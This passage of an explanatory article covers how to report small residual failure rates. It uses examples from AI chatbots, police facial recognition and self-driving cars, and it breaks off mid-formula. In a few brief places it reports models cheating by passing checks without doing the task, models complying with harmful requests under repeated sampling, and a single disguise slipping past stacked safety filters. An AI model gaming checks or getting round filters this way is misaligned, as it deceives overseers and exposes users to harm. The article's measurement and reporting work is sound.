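# Communicating small residual failure rates in risk reporting

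## What a small failure rate tells a reader and what it leaves out

A residual failure rate is the share of a system's uses that still fail with all safety measures in place. Engineers and doctors have long reported such rates for machines and treatments, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now report them for their models. Reports usually give the rate as a percentage, and often state the success rate instead, so a 1 percent failure rate becomes "99 percent safe". Either version can be accurate and still give a reader little idea of how much harm to expect.

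A hypothetical online service answers a million questions about medicines from the public every day, and its operator advertises it as "99 percent safe". The advertisement is true, but a 1 percent failure rate at that volume means 10,000 failures a day, or about 3.65 million a year.

A failure here is an outcome that whoever reports the rate has defined as unwanted. The operator might count every answer with a mistake in it, or only the answers that could hurt somebody, and that choice changes the rate even though the service stays the same. The denominator is what the operator counts failures against, which is answers in the example but could also be users, or miles or alerts for other systems. Exposure is how many times people use the system, or how many people use it, in a stated period. (The word's meaning varies between fields. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering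 textbook, applies it to the people and property in a hazard zone.) The period has to be included because 10,000 failures a day and 10,000 failures a year describe very different services.

Severity is how much harm one failure does. Tail harm is the harm from rare but very severe failures, such as the one answer in a million that leads somebody to take a fatal dose. The 1 percent failure rate doesn't account for either.

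A failure rate is much narrower than what safety engineers mean by risk. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. A residual failure rate leaves out severity. It is also not quite a probability of harm, because a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose before anyone swallows it, and the guide counts the possibility of avoiding harm as part of the probability.

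The same ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which allows for some risk, but warns that the public often understands "safe" as protection from all hazards. It recommends replacing the word, wherever possible, with an indication of the objective, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". An operator who followed this advice would replace "99 percent safe" with something like "99 percent of answers contained no factual error". Readers could then at least ask how the operator checked the answers.

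### How many failures, and whether there will be any

Write n for the number of uses and p for the failure rate. The expected count, meaning the average number of failures to expect, is

expected count = n × p

For the medicine service, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same formula for language models, multiplying the number of queries (n) by the failure rate per query (p). It assumes that queries are independent, meaning that a failure on one query does not change the chance of a failure on another. The formula does not need this assumption, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related. So n × p gives the expected number of failures for any pattern of failures, provided that p is the average rate over the uses being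 counted.

Independence does affect how far the daily count strays from the average. If the service's failures are independent, the count will lie between about 9,800 and 10,200 on roughly 19 days out of 20. If instead the service works perfectly for 99 days and a faulty update makes every answer fail on the hundredth, the average is still 10,000 failures a day. But all one million failures occur on the same day, and an operator who had prepared for 10,000 complaints a day would be overwhelmed.

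For some failures the count matters less than whether any happen at all. If one use fails with probability p, it goes right with probability 1 − p. When uses are independent, the probability that all n of them go right is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

LibreTexts' *At Least One Rule and Tree Diagrams*, a page from an introductory statistics course, gives the last step as a general rule, which is to subtract the probability of "none" from 1. If some uses are riskier than others, each use has its own p, and the product of the separate (1 − p) terms replaces (1 − p)^n. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this more general form because some queries to a language model can be far more likely than others to elicit a harmful answer.

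If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each use, and people use the system a million times, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. The expected number is an average over many runs of a million uses, though readers sometimes take it to mean that exactly one failure will happen. About 37 percent of runs contain no failure, another 37 percent contain exactly one, 18 percent contain two, and 8 percent contain three or more. The runs with several failures offset the runs with none, which brings the average to 1.

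The two formulas behave quite differently as exposure grows. For the same one-in-a-million failure:

| Uses | Expected count | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

While the expected count is well below 1, the two columns nearly agree, and either will do. Once the expected count passes about 3, the chance of at least one failure stays close to 1, so it no longer distinguishes a system that fails ten times from one that fails ten thousand times. The expected count is therefore more useful for ordinary failures. The chance of at least one is the better figure when a single failure would be too many, as when Jones and colleagues ask whether a model will give out dangerous instructions even once.

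The table also shows why a failure rate of "one in a million" offers little reassurance unless the report also gives the number of uses. The statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller observed that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen (quoted in MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*). At that rate, a test of 10,000 uses would probably find no failures, but the system would fail about ten times in its first ten million uses.

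Unlike the expected count, the chance of at least one failure depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose the one-in-a-million failures all fall on one day in every thousand. At a million uses a day, the expected count is still 1 a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day drops from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, and each bad day has a thousand failures. Anyone who quotes the 63 percent should have some reason to think the failures are independent. A shared cause, such as a software update that reaches every user at once, is a reason to doubt that they are.

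### Absolute and relative change

Reports often describe failure rates as changes between an old version and a new one. Suppose the operator modifies the medicine service and wrong doses rise from 2 in 10,000 answers to 3 in 10,000. The absolute change is the difference between the two rates, one more in 10,000. The relative change is that difference divided by the starting rate, or 50 percent more. Both statements are correct. A critic would probably quote the 50 percent and the operator the one in 10,000, since readers react differently to the same number in different forms. Spiegelhalter stressed this effect of framing in *The Spring Lecture*, a talk to actuaries on communicating risk.

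A relative change leaves out the starting rate. If wrong doses rose from 2,000 to 3,000 in every 10,000 answers, that would also be a 50 percent increase, and 1,000 more answers in every 10,000 would be wrong. EUFIC's *Absolute risk vs. relative risk*, a short guide to health headlines, calls relative risks meaningless without the absolute or baseline risk, which is perhaps a little strong. It is useful to know that a new filter removes half of a service's failures, and the same reduction may hold for another service with a different starting rate. But nobody can work out from "half" how many people the filter protects.

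Readers still need to know how many answers a system gives before they can convert an absolute change in its failure rate into a number of failures. One more wrong dose per 10,000 answers means 100 more wrong doses a day for a service that gives a million answers a day, and one more for a service that gives 10,000.

Relative changes can also mislead in two smaller ways. They are not symmetrical, so a rise from 2 to 3 is 50 percent, while a fall from 3 to 2 is 33 percent. They also depend on whether one starts from failures or successes. In the example, the share of answers without a wrong dose falls from 99.98 percent to 99.97 percent, a relative fall of about 0.01 percent. An operator who gives only the success rate can report accurate numbers and still make a 50 percent increase in wrong doses hard to notice.

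### The same rate with different harm

Two hypothetical systems each have a failure rate of 1 percent and are used a million times a day. One drafts office letters, and its failures are typing errors. The other calculates drug doses for hospital patients, and its failures are wrong doses. Every figure discussed so far is the same for both: the rate, the exposure, the expected count of 10,000 failures a day, and the near-certainty of at least one failure. Yet most people would readily accept the letter writer and want the dose calculator switched off the same day.

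Risk can be summarized as an expected value, which is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the harm it does, added up over all kinds. TU Delft's textbook uses this as its main definition of risk, and it works for many purposes. But as the textbook acknowledges, a single value does not show whether the risk consists of many small consequences or a few large and improbable ones. This matters when harms differ greatly in size. Suppose one service costs a user 1 euro in one use out of every hundred, and another costs a user 10,000 euros in one use out of every million. Both cost an average of one cent per use. Over a million uses, 10,000 people each lose 1 euro to the first service and will hardly notice, while one person loses 10,000 euros to the second and may be ruined.

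Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject defining risk as probability times consequence. They argue that this product equates a frequent mild harm with a rare severe one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They instead define risk as a list of scenarios in which something goes wrong, each with its probability and consequence. Sorting the list by severity yields a curve that shows, for any level of damage, the chance of damage at least that bad.

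The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because TU Delft recommends the same kind of curve alongside the expected value. Either way, the consequence for someone who reports failures is much the same. They can use a total or an average as a summary, but they have to keep the lines for the worst failures visible beside it. If 9,999 of the medicine service's daily failures are misspelt drug names and the other is a fatal dose, the "1 percent" failure rate almost entirely reflects spelling errors and doesn't reveal the fatal dose.

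Kaplan and Garrick also address the objection that a list of scenarios can never be complete, which applies to any failure rate. They propose adding a line called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Published failure rates rarely include such a line. They cover only the failures that somebody defined and looked for, so a kind of failure that nobody defined adds nothing to the rate, however often it happens.

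The rate also doesn't show which users the failures affect. The medicine service's 10,000 daily failures might be spread evenly over all its users, or they might all fall on the 20,000 questions a day that arrive in one minority language. In the second case, half of those questions would get a bad answer and everyone else would get none, but the overall rate would still be 1 percent.

### Why reports use percentages at all

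Percentages let readers compare services of different sizes, which counts alone do not. Suppose that a rival medicine service produces only 500 failures a day, compared with 10,000 for the first, but answers just 10,000 questions a day. Its failure rate is 5 percent, which is higher than the first service's, so a patient would do better with the first service if the failures are equally serious. Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they compare disease between populations. *Measures of occurrence of disease and other health-related events*, a textbook chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, gives the example of city A with 100 cases of lung cancer and city B with 50. Readers can't tell where the disease is more frequent without knowing how many people live in each city.

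Counts can also mislead over time. If half the users leave, the number of failures will fall by about half even though the service is no better. A service that halves its failure rate while its use triples will produce more failures than before. The rate separates how well the system works from how much people use it. It is more relevant to someone about to ask one question, as long as that question resembles the ones behind the rate, while a regulator or a hospital that has to deal with the consequences needs the count. A report that gives the rate and the number of uses serves both, because readers can multiply the two to get the expected number of failures.

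Someone who has to report or judge a small failure rate can start by defining the failure and its denominator, then find the highest rate consistent with the test results, estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary tests to detect, and convert the rate into numbers of people and events. The next steps are to break the failures down by situation, group and severity, choose the words and numbers, make comparisons, and state the uncertainty. All of these steps are needed before judging whether the remaining failures are acceptable or checking the claims in a published AI safety report.

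## Define the failure and what it is counted against

In one week, the medicine service gives 7 million answers, spread over 2 million conversations with 1 million users. Its operator defines a failure as an answer that states a wrong dose, and finds 1,400 of them. Some people get more than one, so the wrong doses turn up in 1,200 conversations and reach 1,000 users. Most answers mention no dose at all; only 70,000 do. The operator can now choose between four accurate failure rates:

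| Counted against | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,400 ÷ 7,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Conversations | 1,200 ÷ 2,000,000 | 0.06% |
| Users in the week | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Answers that state a dose | 1,400 ÷ 70,000 | 2% |

The highest rate is a hundred times the lowest. The 2 percent rate is the relevant one for someone asking how many tablets to take, because its denominator includes only cases at risk, meaning uses in which the failure could have happened, and leaves out the remaining 6.93 million answers. The other three rates depend heavily on what else people do with the service. If the operator adds a tool for looking up pharmacy opening hours and the number of answers doubles, the rate per answer drops to 0.01 percent, even though the same 1,000 people still get a wrong dose.

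The report also has to state what counts as a failure. If the operator ignored doses that are off by less than a tenth, the 1,400 failures might become 300. A workable definition lets two people sort the same answers separately and mostly agree on which ones failed.

### People in distress and bad answers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two user percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

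Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01 percent of messages but among 0.07 percent of users, a rate seven times as high. Both figures can be right, because one worrying message in a week is enough to count a user, and most people in distress also send ordinary messages. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, 0.01 percent of messages is 0.0021 worrying messages per user. Dividing that by 0.07 percent gives three worrying messages for each user who shows signs.

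The same division doesn't work for suicide, because the two figures use different definitions as well as different denominators. OpenAI's figure of 0.05 percent of messages includes both implicit and explicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The figure of 0.15 percent of users includes only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Readers also can't add the categories to get a total, because some users appear in more than one. Another 0.15 percent figure covers users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three user rates add up to 0.37 percent, or about 3 million people if nobody appears twice. If the categories overlap as much as possible, the total is 1.2 million. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly figure can also count people more than once. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000,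 but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. Readers can't tell from the weekly rate alone which is closer. OpenAI also cautions that its detection system flags some conversations wrongly, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

All of these figures count people in distress, not bad answers, so 0.15 percent is not ChatGPT's failure rate. It includes people who mention suicide and get a careful reply that points to a crisis line, which is how the system is intended to work.

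In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that the updated model's answers complied with its desired behavior 91 percent of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the remaining 9 percent to 1.2 million people would give 108,000 people a week who received a bad answer, but that estimate is unreliable because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. The company states that error rates on them do not represent average production traffic, the real requests that users send.

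The 108,000 could be far too high for that reason. It could also be too low, because it multiplies a failure rate per answer (9 percent) by a number of people (1.2 million). Suppose only 1 percent of real answers to people in crisis fall short, and each person gets 20 answers in a week. If failures are independent, 18 percent of these people, or about 218,000, would get at least one such answer.

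OpenAI estimated that, in real traffic, the update cut the rate of answers falling short of its desired behavior by 65 percent for suicide and self-harm, 65 percent for challenging mental health conversations and about 80 percent for emotional reliance. But these are relative changes without starting rates, so readers can't tell how many bad answers remain. If OpenAI had published either the old rate or the new one, readers could have worked out the other.

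### Challenge sets and production traffic

The test conversations are a challenge set, a collection of cases that testers choose because they are hard. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a developer would have to search about 10 million ordinary messages to find 1,000 relevant ones. Most of those would probably be easy, and two versions of a model might handle nearly all of them equally well. A challenge set shows the differences between versions with far fewer cases.

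A failure rate measured on a challenge set is misleading when applied to ordinary use. Suppose a medicine service receives a million questions a day, and 1,000 of them are confused messages from people who may have taken an overdose. The service fails on 20 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest, which makes 200 failures among the overdose questions and 999 among the others, or 0.12 percent overall. Anyone who applied the 20 percent rate from a challenge set of overdose questions to all traffic would expect 200,000 failures a day, when there are about 1,200. The 0.12 percent rate from production traffic is also misleading when applied to the overdose questions, because it implies about one failure a day among the people in most danger, when there are 200.

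A common response is that challenge sets are at least good for measuring improvement. They are, up to a point. OpenAI's figures allow a comparison of the improvement on its challenge sets with the improvement it estimated in production:

| Topic | Failures on the challenge set, before and after | Reduction on the challenge set | Estimated reduction in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
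| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Results improve on all three topics, but on two of them the challenge set makes the improvement look considerably larger. This may be partly because of how OpenAI built the sets. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's report on the model's safety tests at release, describes sets built around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would do better on such a set than the model whose weaknesses were used to build it.

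The addendum's labels can also mislead. It lists the results under the heading "Production Benchmarks", although it repeats the warning that the error rates do not represent production traffic. It defines failure differently from the announcement, which describes a mental health score of 92 percent as compliance with desired behavior. The addendum reports 0.926, apparently for the same test, as the share of answers without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. An answer can be clumsy or incomplete without breaking any policy, so it is hard to tell whether the other 7 or 8 percent are dangerous or merely imperfect. Possible mistakes by the graders add to this uncertainty.

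Tests can also be easier than ordinary use. A briefing on police facial recognition by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that error rates rise outside testing environments, where crowds, poor images and partly hidden faces make the task harder. So a failure rate should come with a description of the cases it was measured on, including who chose them and why. For AI models, the most useful report would give both the challenge set result and an estimate for production traffic. OpenAI has since begun to forecast failure rates in production by replaying past traffic.

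### False alerts per face and per alert

British police and their critics have argued for years about the right denominator for the error rate of live facial recognition. The system uses cameras in a public place to compare every passer-by's face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. A false alert occurs when the system wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the list.

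London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted 10 false alerts. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives this as a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, or about one in 300,000 faces. POST reports that the system produced 2,077 alerts in that period. As a share of alerts, the false alert rate was 0.48 percent, or about one in 208, which is more than 1,400 times the rate per face.

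Both rates are low now, but they were not always. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, counted 150 false alerts among roughly 175 in the force's deployments from 2016 to May 2023, or about 85 percent. At the time, the police quoted a rate of one in 6,000 faces, or 0.017 percent. The two figures differ because one is a share of alerts and the other a share of faces. At one deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false, so false alerts were 0.08 percent of faces and 87.5 percent of alerts.

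An independent study of six earlier London trials produced three rates from one set of events. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* reports that about four in five matches were wrong, while the police put the error rate at 0.1 percent of faces. Big Brother Watch cites the same study for a figure of 64 percent, which covers only the 22 matches that led officers to stop someone.

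The critics' 85 percent also has a weakness, because it pools seven years in which the results changed a great deal. In Big Brother Watch's list of deployments, the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival alone accounts for 95 of the 150 false alerts. The deployments from 2022 to May 2023 produced three false alerts out of 19. So the pooled figure was a poor guide to what an officer could expect from an alert in 2023, and it is even less reliable now.

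The rate per alert also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past, not just on the accuracy of the software. With ten false alerts and 2,067 true ones, 0.48 percent of alerts are false. If the same cameras scanned three million faces with only ten wanted people among them, found all ten, and again produced ten false alerts, half of the alerts would be false although the software was no worse. Big Brother Watch describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a deployment scans 100,000 people and produces 17 false alerts and no true ones. The police could report an error rate of 0.017 percent of people scanned, even though every alert was wrong.

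Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Big Brother Watch (2026) called this a "100% fail rate". Per face, the rate was below 0.0002 percent, which is lower than the Metropolitan Police's. The 100 percent figure is correct, but because it rests on a single alert, it is nearly worthless as an estimate of how often future alerts will be wrong. The per-face rate is an equally poor summary of a trial that cost more than £320,000 and led to no arrests from alerts. It is close to the rate from a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Metropolitan Police reported one false alert in almost half a million faces, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). The force is now building on that pilot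 as it expands its use of live facial recognition.

Whichever denominator is used, the false alert rate doesn't count wanted people who pass the cameras unnoticed. A system that never raised an alert would have a perfect rate per face but miss every wanted person. Police can set the system to raise an alert only for very close matches, which will usually reduce false alerts and increase misses.

The two sides also disagree about what should count as a failure. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The police figures are consistent with this, as 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests. But watchlists also include people such as sex offenders whose compliance with court conditions the police want to check, and the police count an alert for such a person as a success. The failure rate also depends on how uncertain alerts are classified.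 A deployment in Hammersmith on 8 January 2026 produced eight alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists seven as confirmed true alerts and one as an unconfirmed true alert, and gives a false alert rate of 0 percent. If the unconfirmed alert was a mistake, the rate per alert was 12.5 percent.

Critics have also used the number of false alerts as a denominator, which is easy to misread. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the 10 people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The police responded that the sample was very small. Comparing a black passer-by's risk of being falsely flagged with anyone else's would require the number of faces scanned in each group.

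### Views of harmful content and people who see it

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the "prevalence" of harmful content, meaning the share of content views that were of material that breaks its rules. US states that sued Meta in 2023 argued that its low prevalence figures were misleading, because its own surveys found that users encountered harmful content far more often than those figures suggested.

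A low rate per view and a high rate per person can both be true. At a hypothetical prevalence of 0.05 percent, teenagers who each view 2,000 posts a week would see an average of one harmful post a week. If harmful posts reach teenagers independently, 63 percent of them will see at least one that week. Feeds are personalized, though, so some teenagers will see much more than others. If a tenth of the teenagers received all the harmful posts, they would see an average of ten each, and the prevalence would still be 0.05 percent. Surveys can detect this difference, but respondents may misremember, and they report what upset them whether or not it broke a rule. A gap between prevalence and survey results therefore reflects different definitions of harm as well as different denominators.

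### Choosing the denominator

The best denominator matches the decision the reader has to make. Someone wondering whether to walk past a police camera needs the rate per face. An officer deciding how to approach a person picked out by an alert needs the rate per alert, as does anyone deciding how far to trust alerts in general. A rate per person per year is more useful to someone who walks past the cameras every day. At one false alert in 300,000 scans, a person scanned 500 times a year has about a one in 600 chance of a false alert that year. A crisis service planning its staffing can use the number of chatbot users in distress each week. A parent deciding whether a depressed teenager should use the chatbot needs the share of conversations with users in distress that contain a bad answer, which OpenAI did not publish with its October figures.

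If another reasonable denominator would give a very different impression, the report should also include the rate for that denominator. Both rates can fit on one line, as in "One false alert per 300,000 faces, and one per 208 alerts." They are most likely to differ widely when the failure can happen in only a small part of all uses, or when a few people experience most of the failures. Two rates are usually enough, because giving every possible rate would make the useful ones hard to find.

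People reporting a failure rate should choose the definition and the denominators before seeing the results, because afterwards it is hard to resist the most flattering combination. If either has to change later, publishing the rate calculated both ways for at least one period lets readers see how much of any improvement comes from the change in method.

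## Find the highest rate the test results allow

Before launch, the operator of the medicine service asks it 1,000 test questions and finds no wrong doses. The true failure rate could still be above zero. A service that gives a wrong dose once in every 2,000 answers would pass this test 61 percent of the time. But finding no failures makes high rates implausible, and the operator can calculate an upper limit, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

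### No failures in n trials

At a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent trials all go right is again (1 − p)^n, so a clean test becomes less likely as the rate rises. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

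upper limit ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3 percent, or 1 in 333. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The true failure rate may be far lower than the upper limit, which is not an estimate of that rate. The 95 percent describes the method. If many operators calculated limits this way, at least 95 percent of the limits would lie above the true rates. This does not mean that this particular service has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below 1 in 333.

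### A handful of failures

Suppose a longer test of 10,000 questions produces ten wrong doses. The observed rate is 10 per 10,000, but by chance it could be higher or lower than the true rate. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, excludes true rates that would make this result surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which the chance of ten or more failures is 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of ten or fewer is 2.5 percent. For this test the interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000, so the true rate could plausibly be about half the observed rate or nearly twice it.

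Many reports use a shortcut called the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed rate as p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for AI tests with many questions. It works badly when failures are few:

| Failures in 10,000 trials | Exact 95% interval, per 10,000 | Normal approximation, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
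| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |

With no failures, the shortcut implies that the operator knows the rate to be exactly zero. With one to three, it includes negative rates, which are impossible. (The exact interval for no failures ends at 3.7 and not 3 because it allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5 percent at the top.)

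Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on simulated AI evaluations with known success rates. The "CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and intervals from smaller tests did so less often. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but their simulated models had success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so few had very low failure rates. If failures are rare enough, the approximation can be unreliable even in much larger tests. For example, if the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 questions has a 37 percent chance of finding no failures. The approximation then gives an interval of zero width that misses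 the true rate, so its 95 percent intervals contain the true rate at most 63 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which they consider wider than necessary. For ten failures in 10,000, the Wilson interval is 5.4 to 18.4 per 10,000. The exact interval has the same upper end, so the choice hardly matters to a reader worried about safety. Standard statistical software calculates both.

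### Similar prompts are worth fewer trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials, but AI test questions often come in groups. If a model misunderstands a passage, it is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so the second wrong answer adds less information than the first.

Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on results from Anthropic's models. One reading test, DROP, had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error, the usual measure of how far a result may stray by chance, 3.05 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so the test was only as informative as one with 9,622 ÷ 3.05², or about 1,030, independent questions. This is called its effective sample size. The same calculation gives an effective sample size of about 710 for a 2,500-question mathematics test that repeats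 250 problems in several languages. On a third test the reduction was small, so no fixed correction works for every test.

When a test produces no failures, the operator can't measure how failures group together, but can still calculate the upper limit on the failure rate at the two extremes. Suppose the 1,000 test questions are 50 situations, each reworded 20 times. If the rewordings behave independently, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. If all 20 rewordings of a situation succeed or fail together, there are only 50 independent trials, and the limit is 3/50, or 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is safer to publish, provided the 50 situations are a fair sample of what users ask.

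Current AI tests can use even fewer situations. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measures how often models cheat by passing a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Since 0.8 percent of 25 is a fifth of a scenario, the figure is presumably an average over many runs of each one. It may be accurate for those 25 scenarios but miss cheating in other situations. If a model always cheated in a kind of situation that made up a tenth of all cases, 25 random scenarios would have a 7 percent chance of including none of that kind, and the model would then score zero.

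Asking the same question repeatedly helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition helps no more than tripling the number of questions. Repetition can still reveal failures that a single answer would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. The 74 percent is not a failure rate per answer, because one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a request, but it does show that one safe answer is little evidence about the next answer to the same question.

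### Rates too low for testing

By the rule of three, showing that failures are extremely rare can take an impractical amount of testing. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once. Strictly speaking, the test would have to start again after any change to the software.

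Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish such rates. They also examined a possible way around the problem: having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, two fail together once in a million. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and checking for independence at such low rates would need the same impossible amount of testing. An AI developer who stacks two safety filters has the same problem. If each filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, both may miss the same request far more often than once in a million when the same disguise gets past both.

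*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If people have no strong opinion about a system's reliability beforehand, and it then runs for some time without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For trials, if every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible beforehand, then after n clean trials the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). On that assumption, after its 1,000 clean answers, the medicine service has a 50 percent chance of giving another 1,000 without a wrong dose, and a 0.1 percent chance of getting through a day of a million answers without one.

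Driving is a less extreme case, but it still requires a lot of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly 275 million miles by mid-2026, but a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so fleets can demonstrate an acceptable injury rate in a few million miles. Because the worst failures are usually the rarest, they usually have the weakest test evidence.

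### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three ignores what engineers already know about a system, such as how they built it and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge, called the prior, with the test results. Suppose an earlier version of the medicine service gave two million answers with no wrong doses, and the operator thinks the new version is just as reliable. One million new answers with no wrong doses would then bring the upper limit down to one in a million, whereas the rule of three alone would require three million.

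This works if the new version fails like the old one. An update that improves most answers may introduce an error that the old version never made, and the two million old answers can't rule that out. The operator could count them at half weight to be cautious, but would have to justify that choice too. Bowyer and colleagues similarly argue that in AI tests, an informative prior narrows the interval, but the information needed to choose the prior well is usually missing or unreliable. They assume before testing that all rates are equally plausible, which gives almost the same upper limit as the rule of three for a test with no failures.

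The further a claim goes beyond the test results, the more it depends on the prior. Someone who has 10,000 clean trials and claims a rate below one in a million needs a prior worth another 2.99 million clean trials. The test supplies about 0.3 percent of the evidence, so readers should focus on the prior, which supplies the rest. When the prior matters this much, it helps to publish the upper limit with and without it. Some methods can support lower rates than plain repetition by making failures more frequent during the test and then correcting for that, but they require additional assumptions.

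### When the grader raises false alarms

So far we have assumed that every output in a test is graded correctly. In practice, the grader (the person or program that decides whether an output is a failure) sometimes makes mistakes. Developers often use another AI model as the grader because people can't read millions of answers.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a wrong dose, and the grader judges 99 percent of both wrong and correct answers accurately. Among a million answers, 100 are wrong and 999,900 are correct. The grader flags 99 of the wrong answers, but it also flags 1 percent of the correct ones, or 9,999. The total is 10,098 flags, about 1 percent of all answers, and only about one flag in 100 is right. An operator who published the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate it about a hundredfold.

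OpenAI compares its search for conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. For failures, it is

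corrected failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

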